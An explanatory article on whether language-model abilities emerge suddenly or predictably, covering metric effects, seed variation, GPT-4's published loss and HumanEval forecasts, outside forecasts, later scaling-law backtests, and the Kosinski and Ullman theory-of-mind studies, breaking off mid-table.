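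On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and its Chinese equivalent, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with smoother measures. One of these, the probability of the right option, also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2, and then rose.

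The Brier score was less clear, because it had also been improving before that point. Du and colleagues warned that this improvement did not necessarily mean the models were getting better at answering the questions. With four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5 by the formula they used. If it gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. A smooth curve in LaMDA's Brier scores may likewise partly reflect decreasing overconfidence.

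Du and colleagues therefore found a threshold that the choice of metric does not explain. Scores climbed gradually, rather than leaping, once the loss fell below 2.2. Their result supports the claim that a skill can be absent for a long time and then begin to improve, which is milder than Raskin's "boom".

Zhao and colleagues examined luck as another possible source of jumps. A training run starts from random parameters, set by a number called a seed, and developers usually train a large model only once. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition from 200 different seeds at each size, using sums of up to 35 digits, and then tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed, with few in between.

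As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see a jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs first appeared, well before most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact match had created the two clusters by using a smooth measure instead, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The clusters remained. They also found clusters in larger models with 0.5 billion parameters. For this test, they randomly reset part of a finished model 80 times, retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, and measured its loss on MMLU. The jump between these clusters was real, but much of it concerned the format of the answer rather than a sudden gain in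 knowledge of law or history. Models in one group scored near zero because they failed to give a valid option, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed individual skills during training. They used Pythia, a family of models whose saved copies are public, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, followed by the start of the same sequence, and had to continue it. The answer was a single token, so errors could not compound across tokens in the score.

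The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied with the random seed. Larger models learned the skill earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. If every model in a series trains for the same number of steps, the smaller ones may stop before the skill appears, so a jump during training could also show up as a jump across model sizes.

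Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens the model uses at each step. In the number task, some parts of the model suddenly began to pick out the relevant earlier numbers. When they copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version achieved most of the later version's performance.

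But a graph of probability can also hide early progress, because even a large improvement in the loss hardly moves the line while the probability is very low. The models might have been improving for some time before the visible jump. A second experiment answers this objection better. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to calculate 16 binary digits, each from three particular digits in its input. The loss on individual digits stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. This loss involves no threshold or multiplication, so the jump must have been in the learning itself, at least for this artificial task.

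Other recent evidence is weaker or more indirect. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. Its loss fell smoothly, but the average length of the correct words it wrote rose quickly from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters midway through training. They took this as evidence of a genuine reorganisation. But this measure also relied on exact match, since a word counted as correct only if all its characters were right, and Schaeffer and colleagues' formula would predict much the same pattern.

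*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that some behaviours switched back and forth during training, even when the measure was the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. But performance on ten common benchmarks was stable under the same kind of testing. A model may therefore change abruptly on specially chosen tasks while its results on ordinary ones stay steady.

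Berti and colleagues describe two studies that show the same contrast across model sizes. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and found that models began to learn the biographies suddenly at a certain size, a change that was visible in the loss. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of published models on 12 well-known benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Their method would tend to smooth out jumps, because the models came from many developers and might have gained a skill at different sizes.

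Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that would account for both patterns. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language consists of many small, separate skills, and that models learn each one more or less abruptly. The average loss would be smooth because it averages thousands of small jumps. Scores on a benchmark that draws on many of these skills would usually rise gradually, while scores on one that depends on a particular combination might jump.

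So Raskin's description of a model that fails repeatedly until it suddenly succeeds is accurate for some narrow skills, even under smooth metrics. But it fits the arithmetic scores he used as an example poorly, because the scoring rule accounts for much of their apparent jump. Readers cannot tell from a chart of test scores which kind of jump it shows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and treats it as an open question which of them reflect a change in a model's internal workings.

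### A smooth curve in hindsight

Schaeffer and colleagues called the improvement under their metrics "predictable" as well as smooth, but they gave much weaker evidence that it was predictable. They tested predictions about the shape of a curve, namely that it would become smooth under a different metric and that scores would fall with longer answers. They had the outputs of all four GPT-3 models from the start, and they did not forecast the largest model's score from those of the other three.

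To make such a forecast before training GPT-3, a developer would have had to think to test four-digit addition, choose a metric that would turn out to improve smoothly, and extend its curve from the smaller models. The last step is risky because a smooth curve can still bend later, as the loss did in Wei's phonetic example.

Even a good forecast of p may give a poor forecast of the score, because the multiplication that turns steady progress into a jump also magnifies small errors. Suppose the developer expects a large model to get each token right 90% of the time, give or take five percentage points. For a 20-token answer, the formula gives an exact-match score of 12%, with a range of 4% to 36%.

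Wei considered it an open question whether smooth metrics could predict the scores that people care about. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that continuous metrics are "probably better" for forecasting. Zhao and colleagues' results show another limit on forecasting. Where models of the same size succeed or fail depending on the random seed, a forecaster can give only a probability of success for a single training run.

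Performance on longer tasks is even harder to predict, because applying the formula requires knowing which steps a task involves and how likely the model is to get each one right. Barak pointed out that people often cannot break a complex task into steps until somebody has solved it. He argued that even if a developer could calculate a new model's loss exactly, that might not reveal which tasks the new model would solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

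## What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4, and what it did not

Barak doubted whether even an exact forecast of the loss would reveal what a model can do, and that doubt applies to GPT-4. In its technical report on the model, OpenAI described two forecasts it had made from much smaller models before GPT-4 finished training. One was of GPT-4's final loss and the other of its results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems.

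OpenAI had a practical reason to predict GPT-4's performance. Developers normally tune a training method by trial and error, but a run of GPT-4's size costs too much for that. OpenAI therefore put much of the project's effort into software and training methods that would behave the same way at every scale, so that it could do the tuning on small models. The forecast then served as a check on the large run, because a final loss well above the predicted value would probably have meant that something had gone wrong in training.

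### The loss forecast

OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the usual form of scaling law, in different letters. The floor, c, exists because text is never fully predictable. No model, however good, can be certain what a programmer will name a variable, for example. The rest of the loss, aC^b, shrinks as the compute C grows, because b is negative. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4's compute is 1, so its predicted loss is a + c.

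Leaving out the floor can cause a large error over a long extrapolation. Suppose the true constants are a = 0.3, b = −0.15 and c = 1. A model with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute will have a loss of 2.69, one with a ten-thousandth will have 2.19, and the full-sized model will have 1.30. A forecaster with only the two small models would see the loss fall by 18% for ten times the compute. If they left out the floor, they would predict four more falls of 18%, to a loss of 0.98, which is below the floor of 1. To estimate the floor as well, the forecaster needs at least three small models, and a few more to test whether the formula fits.

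OpenAI fitted a curve to small models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It forecast GPT-4's final loss from this curve shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, so a model could not do well by having memorised it. OpenAI reported that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

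If so, this was an impressive extrapolation. Brown and colleagues had extended an earlier loss trend by a factor of a hundred when they trained GPT-3, and OpenAI had now extrapolated by a factor of ten thousand. But nobody outside the company could check the result. OpenAI showed the outcome only as a point on a chart and gave no figures for the predicted loss, the actual loss or the three constants. It also kept GPT-4's training compute secret, and outsiders could not measure the loss themselves because the test text was private.

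OpenAI also published the forecast and the outcome together, so readers had to take its word for when it made the forecast and could not tell whether it had made others that failed. Still, earlier research on scaling laws makes the claim plausible, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to forecast accurately because it relied on small models to tune a very expensive one. The more important limitation is that the forecast covers a single average over OpenAI's own code, not any particular skill.

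### The HumanEval forecast

The second forecast is closer to what the critics were talking about, because it concerns something a model can do. Each HumanEval problem describes a Python function for the model to write, and a program then tests whether the function works. The model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed.

OpenAI found an approximate power law that relates pass rates to compute:

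−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

The natural logarithm of the model's pass rate on a problem is 0 if the model always succeeds and negative otherwise. The left side averages these logarithms over a set of problems P, written E_P, and reverses the sign, so a lower number is better, as with a loss. On the right, α and k are positive constants, so the number shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

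The table shows how a forecast would work, using invented constants, α = 0.5 and k = 0.2. Compute is again given as a fraction of the full run.

| Compute | α · C^(−k) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.99 | 14% |
| 1/100 | 1.26 | 28% |
| 1/10 | 0.79 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 61% |

The last column converts the logarithms back to pass rates, so e^(−1.99) becomes 14% and e^(−0.50) becomes 61%. OpenAI's small models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In this example, a developer with only such small models would have measured a pass rate of 14% or less on all of them and forecast 61% for the large one.

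A "typical" pass rate is found by averaging the logarithms of a model's pass rates on individual problems and converting the result back to a percentage, whereas the usual benchmark score is an ordinary average. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but its typical pass rate is 30%, because low pass rates pull down an average of logarithms much more. GPT-4's published score on HumanEval was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's published forecasts were for average logarithms on groups of problems, not for the 67.0% score.

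The logarithm also limits which problems a forecast can cover. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solved would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems, about 9%, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training and used only information from before training began. It published a chart for just one group, the third easiest, where it called the predictions "very accurate". The company said its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, with the main exception that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

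OpenAI did not explain this miss. One possible reason is that the formula implies that enough compute will raise the pass rate on any group of problems to 100%. The forecast for easy problems would be close to 100%, where even a small shortfall looks large on a logarithmic scale. If the forecast were 98% and the result 93%, the left side of the formula would be 0.07 instead of 0.02. A few ambiguous problem descriptions or faulty tests could cause such a shortfall.

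The choice of problems matters more for the 2023 dispute. OpenAI's method measures a weak skill in small models very precisely and then extends the trend, so it works only for skills that small models already have to some degree. It therefore can't forecast emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues define them. If Schaeffer and colleagues were right that small models do have many of these abilities but succeed too rarely for small tests to detect, testers could forecast some of them by making far more attempts. But if the small models never succeed, there is no trend to extend. OpenAI published no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, where GPT-4 was most likely to gain an ability that smaller models lacked.

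Even within HumanEval, OpenAI could predict only an average. It noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow. A developer could therefore estimate accurately how a model would do on a group of problems without knowing which ones it would solve.

### A trend that reversed

Directly after reporting these results, OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". It took its example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

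In the task, called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of losing $10. On average she would gain $38, so she is right to take the bet even if she loses. The prompt includes solved examples in which good bets always win and bad ones always lose, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. A model will answer incorrectly if it judges the bet by its outcome, as the examples suggest, instead of by the average gain.

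OpenAI plotted accuracy for GPT-4 and several of its predecessors, including the smaller models ada, babbage and curie. Accuracy had been declining as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline. The HumanEval formula could not have fit this pattern, because a power law with positive constants can only improve with compute.

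OpenAI pointed out that a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and three colleagues, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, had reported similar reversals. The paper found that performance on some tasks gets worse up to a certain model size and then recovers. A careful forecaster could therefore have known that a reversal was possible, but not that GPT-4 would show one. One explanation, though easier to suggest after seeing the curve than before, is that medium-sized models are good enough to detect the misleading pattern in the examples, while larger ones can also do the calculation.

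According to a footnote in the same report, OpenAI checked whether test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data and discovered that parts of BIG-Bench had "inadvertently" got in, so it left BIG-Bench out of its results. Most of Wei and colleagues' emergent tasks came from BIG-Bench, as did much of the evidence in the Stanford reply. The debate about emergence therefore had no clean GPT-4 results from OpenAI on the benchmark it relied on heavily.

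The leak is evidence that OpenAI did not know exactly what it had trained GPT-4 on. That is a gap in its records rather than in its knowledge of how the model works, but it matters for forecasting because scaling laws compare models trained on similar data. OpenAI also deliberately added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks to the training data. One was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, on which GPT-4 scored 92.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%. OpenAI checked separately for the GSM8K test questions and advised readers to treat GPT-4's result as between an ordinary few-shot score and the score of a model specially trained for the test. Nobody can tell from the two models' scores how much of the gain came from scale.

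OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs began, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. This would be stricter than its procedure for GPT-4's loss, which it forecast after the run had started.

### From loss to ability

The exam results in the same report show how much a single loss figure leaves out. The difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was one number, but OpenAI found that scores changed by very different amounts from one exam to the next.

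| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Language (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| LeetCode, easy problems | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

AP exams are for American secondary-school students, and the GRE is for applicants to graduate school. LeetCode is a collection of programming exercises, and Codeforces holds programming contests. GPT-4 went from failing calculus to a good mark but made no progress on two writing tests. Even within programming, it more than doubled its score on easy exercises while its contest rating stayed below that of 95% of human competitors. OpenAI published no advance forecast for any of these results. Its HumanEval forecast would have been little help in predicting them, although half of them also come from programming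 tests.

The researchers Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this gap a year and a half before GPT-4's release, in an online conversation transcribed in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021). Shulman expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, expected more sudden changes. Yudkowsky estimated that a bigger budget and better methods would give GPT-4 about 30 times the "oomph" of GPT-3, but he wrote "I don't know" about what this would mean for its impact.

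He added that he would not be very surprised if benchmark results stayed on trend but GPT-4 didn't seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. He compared this to Moore's Law, a long-running trend of improvement in computer chips. He argued that people kept the graphs looking steady by changing what they plotted, while home computers became much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020. In his view, the graphs are fragile, and what they mean for ordinary users breaks down even earlier.

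Shulman replied that people's impressions of how much sense a model makes had correlated well with benchmark scores, and that he expected this to continue. Because scaling laws had held while compute grew by a factor of 10⁸ or 10⁹, he was fairly confident that the trends would continue for another factor of 100 or so, but not for another factor of 10¹⁰. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the next model than it might appear, since Yudkowsky thought a break was more likely somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

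Their exchange was mostly about the step from benchmark scores to how capable a model seems. The same objection applies more strongly to the earlier step, from loss to benchmark scores, because a benchmark, unlike loss, tests something in particular. OpenAI's loss forecast did not cover either step.

The outcome favoured Shulman. OpenAI showed human reviewers answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 user prompts, without telling them which was which, and the reviewers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI had trained both models further to follow instructions, so some of the difference may come from that extra training. GPT-3.5 was also more recent than GPT-3, the model Yudkowsky had in mind. But GPT-4 clearly seemed better to people, though Yudkowsky had only said that the opposite would not surprise him much.

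His more general point still holds. Du and colleagues showed that low loss and high ability go together, but they learned which scores went with which loss by testing models that already existed. GPT-4's developers expected a lower loss than any earlier model had reached, so to predict a new skill they would have had to extrapolate twice, first from compute to loss and then from loss to the skill.

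### An outsider's forecast

Before GPT-4 came out, many people were guessing what it would be able to do. The blogger nostalgebraist refused to, arguing in *gpt-4 prediction* that nobody could make specific numerical predictions in a way that was "more than trivially informed", and that making them was a form of gambling at best.

In February 2023, a month before the model's release, Stephen McAleese published *GPT-4 Predictions*, in which he tried to predict what GPT-4 would be like using only public information and explained every step.

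McAleese assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months, which gave a middle estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute. He then used DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which covered how to divide compute between model size and training text, to assume 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. He put these into DeepMind's formula for the loss, which adds a floor of 1.69 to one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the training text grows. The result for GPT-4 was 1.87, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3.

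McAleese's last step was to predict ability from loss. He calculated the losses of five earlier models in the same way and fitted a straight line relating them to the models' scores on MMLU, the 57-subject test. At a loss of 1.87, the line gave GPT-4 a score of 78.9%, which would beat the record of 75.2% held by a version of PaLM with extra training. GPT-4 actually scored 86.4%.

How good this forecast looks depends on whether one compares scores or errors. McAleese's predicted score was 7.5 percentage points too low, which does not sound bad for someone with no inside information. But he expected GPT-4 to get 21.1% of the questions wrong and it got 13.6% wrong, so he predicted about one and a half times as many errors as it made. Comparing errors is usually more informative when a model is approaching a perfect score. People who rely on its answers care how often it is wrong, and halving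 the errors from 20% to 10% is a bigger achievement than the ten extra points suggest.

McAleese's forecast partly answers nostalgebraist. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 would only equal the existing record would have been 11.2 points too low, and McAleese's calculation came closer than that. But the line from loss to MMLU was an unreliable basis for the forecast. An error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted score by about 2 points. Even a forecaster who knew the loss to two decimal places could have been many points out. GPT-3 and Gopher had almost the same calculated loss, 2.00 and 1.99, yet they scored 43.9% and 60.0%. Their training data differed, and the formula accounts only for the amount of text.

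A straight line also can't be right in the long run, because McAleese's would give a score of about 116% if the loss fell to its floor of 1.69. Because OpenAI disclosed neither the compute nor the amount of training text, outsiders could not tell which of his steps had caused the error, or whether several errors had partly cancelled out.

McAleese did not claim that his method could forecast new skills. He warned that GPT-4 might have "unexpected new capabilities", citing GPT-3's arithmetic as a precedent, and thought these could make the model more impressive than its loss implied. He also missed one major ability, image input. Relying on remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he expected GPT-4 to handle only text. He could not have predicted image input from a scaling law, because it was a design decision. OpenAI knew about it, so an ability can surprise people outside a company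 even when its developers expected it.

### Forecasting test scores since 2023

Researchers soon tried to reproduce OpenAI's HumanEval result publicly. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues measured very low pass rates by having small models attempt each problem repeatedly until they succeeded. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they forecast its score on a programming benchmark to within 0.05 percentage points. But the model was small even by 2023 standards, and on some other tasks the pass rate rose faster than the standard formula allows.

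Multiple-choice scores were hard to predict for a different reason. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer, who also led the mirage preprint, and his colleagues pointed out that a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. If the other three get 25%, 25% and 20%, the model earns the point. If they get 40%, 20% and 10%, it doesn't. The probability of the right answer may follow a smooth trend while the most probable wrong answer changes from one model size to the next.

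*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's type of formula directly. Schaeffer and his two co-authors on the mirage preprint wrote it with Noam Levi. They used eight Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and copies saved during their training. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder mathematics benchmark, many times each.

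Unlike OpenAI, they averaged the pass rates before taking the logarithm, so that a few problems the model never solved would not spoil the calculation. They also added a floor to the formula. For one attempt at each GSM8K problem, the fitted floor was about 2, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 14%. Taken literally, this means that no amount of compute could get a model of this type past 14%. GPT-4 scored 92.0%, with different training data and chain-of-thought prompting, so such a floor may be little evidence about language models in general.

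Schaeffer and Levi's team backtested the formula. They fitted it to models trained with less compute, used it to forecast the result of the model trained with the most, and compared the forecast with the real result. Forecasts for a single attempt became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When all the models in the fit were below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants were unstable.

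Even the reliable forecasts were off by about 10%, measured on the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size would put the forecast as low as 3.7% or as high as 6.7%. A developer could use such a forecast to know roughly what to expect, but its accuracy is modest given that it was made from models already quite close to the target.

OpenAI said that it had made accurate forecasts from models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The backtest doesn't contradict this. OpenAI had trained its small models to make these forecasts, predicted performance on programming instead of mathematics, and left out the problems that small models could not solve. Many of the Pythia models were copies from partway through training, which may not follow the same curve as finished ones. But the backtest does suggest that OpenAI's result would not necessarily hold for another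 test or another family of models.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried two alternative formulas. The first treated model size and the amount of training text separately. It fitted the existing results more closely but was not much better at predicting the model trained with the most compute, so a close fit to past models does not guarantee a good forecast. The second used the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. Its constants hardly changed even when the researchers fitted it to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. Developers can measure that probability only on an existing model, so they would have to forecast it before using the formula on a model they had not yet trained.

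A forecast from compute alone also misses the effect of prompt length on scores. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, included prompt length in a formula that they fitted to 12 versions of two Llama 2 models from Meta, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used 65,500 test questions in arithmetic, common sense and translation, and put up to 511 solved examples in the prompt. The formula predicts that extra examples help a lot at first, then less and less, until the prompt is too long for the model to handle and performance collapses.

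They then applied the formula to five models they had not used to fit it. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above or below the forecast.

| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |
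| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |

The forecasts were best for the largest Llama 2 model, which came from the same family as the models in the fit. The largest error, 26 points, was for a small Google model that had used less compute than any model in the fit. Compute evidently predicted that model's abilities poorly, perhaps because Google had trained it on different data or by different methods. Montgomery and colleagues describe the test as covering three orders of magnitude in compute, but by their own figures the largest of the five models had used about 80 times as much as the smallest, and only about 13 times as much as the largest model in the fit.

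By 2025, researchers could often forecast an average score on an established benchmark to within several points if they had somewhat smaller models of the same family to work from. They could predict more than Raskin's remark about arithmetic suggests, but far from everything a new model would be able to do. All of these methods rely on earlier scores on a set of test questions, so they cannot forecast a skill that nobody has thought to test.

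## Theory of mind, reported after the models were in use

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want, was Harris and Raskin's main example of a skill that people discovered only after companies released the models. Their claim is unusually easy to check because the models and the studies have clear dates.

Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with a false-belief story, a method that Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Ann moves the ball to a box. The child must then say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket. To get it, the child must keep track of what Sally believes as well as where the ball is.

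### Kosinski's preprint of February 2023

The talk's example came from Michal Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, tested nine language models on false-belief stories. The models might have memorised the classic stories from their training text, so research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new ones. Half followed the Sally and Ann pattern, and the other half involved a container with a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside.

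After each story, the model had to complete an unfinished sentence. When the sentence described Sam opening the bag and looking inside, GPT-3.5, the newest model, gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. When it described what Sam believed was in the bag, the model gave "chocolate" 99%. Kosinski worried that the word "believes" might hint that Sam was wrong, so a third sentence said only that she was delighted to have found the bag and loved eating a food that the model had to name. The model still preferred "chocolate", at 82%.

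Kosinski also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate, and made the same kind of swap in every other story. A model got credit for a story only if it completed all three sentences correctly in both versions. Someone guessing between the two words would get all six right once in 64 attempts, on average.

As a further check, he took one story of each kind and shuffled the words of each 10,000 times. GPT-3.5 gave the right combination of answers for 3% of the shuffled versions of the popcorn story and 11% of those of the other story. Guessing would have given 12.5%. Its success on the real stories therefore depended on more than which words they contained.

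Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the stories. The largest GPT-3 model from 2020 solved about 30%, below the average of 43% for five-year-olds in an earlier study. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, about the same as seven-year-olds, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved about 93%, about the same as nine-year-olds.

Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Human writing is full of characters who believe different things, so a program that predicts text would do better if it could track their beliefs. He also wrote that AI models had become too complex for people to understand how they work or to derive their abilities from their design, which was close to the critics' conclusion. He hoped that psychological tests would help researchers keep up with the models.

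### The dates in the talk

About a month after the preprint appeared, Harris and Raskin said that GPT had no theory of mind in 2018 and barely any in 2019. They said it then reached the "strategy level" of a four-year-old in 2020, a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost a nine-year-old by November 2022.

The ages for 2022 match Kosinski's preprint, but the phrase "strategy level" overstates its findings. The speakers linked the scores with a chatbot's disturbing remarks to the journalist Kevin Roose, as if the tests had measured skill at manipulating people. Kosinski had tested only whether models could complete sentences about a character's mistaken belief.

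The speakers then said, "We only discovered that AI had grown this capability last month." Raskin asked whether it had been out for two years, and Harris agreed. "Last month" matches the date of Kosinski's preprint, but "two years" contradicts the timeline they had just given. By February 2023, the January 2022 model had been out for about 13 months and the November 2022 model for about three. Only the 2020 model, which they compared to a four-year-old, had been available for two years.

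The confusion comes from treating a series of models as one. OpenAI trained newer versions that scored higher on false-belief stories than the GPT-3 model of 2020, which did not itself improve while people were using it. The three-month delay for the highest-scoring version is not much longer than an outside researcher might need to run the tests and write up the results. The speakers gave no evidence about whether OpenAI had run similar tests itself, so their example shows when the public learned of the result but not when OpenAI did.

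### Earlier tests that found little

In his preprint, Kosinski cites three earlier studies of theory of mind in language models, from 2018, 2021 and 2022, and says that the models in them struggled with simple tasks. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues tested GPT-3 in the most recent of these, *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, four months before his preprint appeared.

The test used computer-generated stories of the Sally and Ann type, with 1,342 questions about what the characters believed. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 scored at most 60%, even with solved examples in the prompt. It scored 90–100% on questions about where the objects really were, so it could follow the events of a story but not what the characters knew about them.

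On a second test, about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, GPT-3 scored 55%, more than 30 points below humans. It often mixed up the people in a story. After a story in which Aubrey babysits Tracy's children to earn money, the model answered that Tracy would next want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might want.

Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones on both tests. Sap and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was probably not the best way to give them social intelligence. They suspected the training text was part of the problem, because it tends to describe the thoughts of main characters and leave out what the writer and reader already know.

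Since at least 2018, researchers had been giving language models a theory-of-mind test that psychologists had used for decades, and had reported that the models available to them did badly. Saying that nobody knew about this skill is therefore misleading if it implies that nobody had looked. GPT-3.5 came out the month after Sap and colleagues posted their results, so they could not have tested it. One model's failure is weak evidence about its successor, so developers who want to know what a new version can do have to repeat old tests as well as invent new ones.

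The January 2022 version is a better case for the critics, because it had been available for about nine months by then. Sap and colleagues tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, and found similar results on the test of everyday situations. If Kosinski's score of 70% reflected a real skill, researchers had missed it for about a year.

### Ullman's altered stories

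Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, replied to Kosinski within the month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He gave GPT-3.5 eight versions of two of the stories, each changed slightly so that the character should no longer hold a false belief.

In one of them, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 should have completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "popcorn", but it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It did better on the sentence about what Sam loves eating, where it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%.

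Ullman originally reported that the model got this second sentence wrong too. He later found that an accidental extra space in his prompt had made "chocolate" the more probable word. The correction weakens his result slightly, but it also shows how easily an irrelevant detail could change the model's answer.

The model also failed on other changes to the story. "Chocolate" was still its most likely answer when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In a story where Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, the model completed a sentence about where Mark thinks the cat is with "basket" (99%).

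Ullman argued that researchers should not simply average such failures with the successes. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 easy multiplication questions, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

Kosinski answered in a later version of his preprint, which he renamed *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. He objected that a few examples of failure, based on two of his 40 stories, could not show how often the model failed. He also suggested that GPT-3.5 might have failed the stories with transparent containers because it did not understand transparency, rather than because it lacked theory of mind.

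The point about frequency is fair, since Ullman did not try to estimate a failure rate and mentioned trying more cases than he described. The point about transparency explains much less, because Sam's inability to read, her friend's advice and Mark's knowledge of what he did with the cat have nothing to do with transparent containers.

### What changed in the peer-reviewed version

Kosinski said that criticism, including Ullman's, had helped him improve his methods. He rewrote the stories to remove unintended clues and gave each one three controls, nearly identical stories in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains.

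These controls catch a shortcut that the first version of the test missed. A model could solve the original bag stories by naming whatever is on the label whenever a sentence concerns Sam's belief. Swapping the popcorn and the chocolate does not expose this shortcut, because the label changes too. But if Sam has looked inside the bag, the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Kosinski had also published an updated summary in March 2023, which added GPT-4. The table shows how the scores and the comparisons with children changed.

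| Model | February 2023 | March 2023 | Final preprint, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | About 30%, below age 5 | About 40%, age 3½ | 0% |
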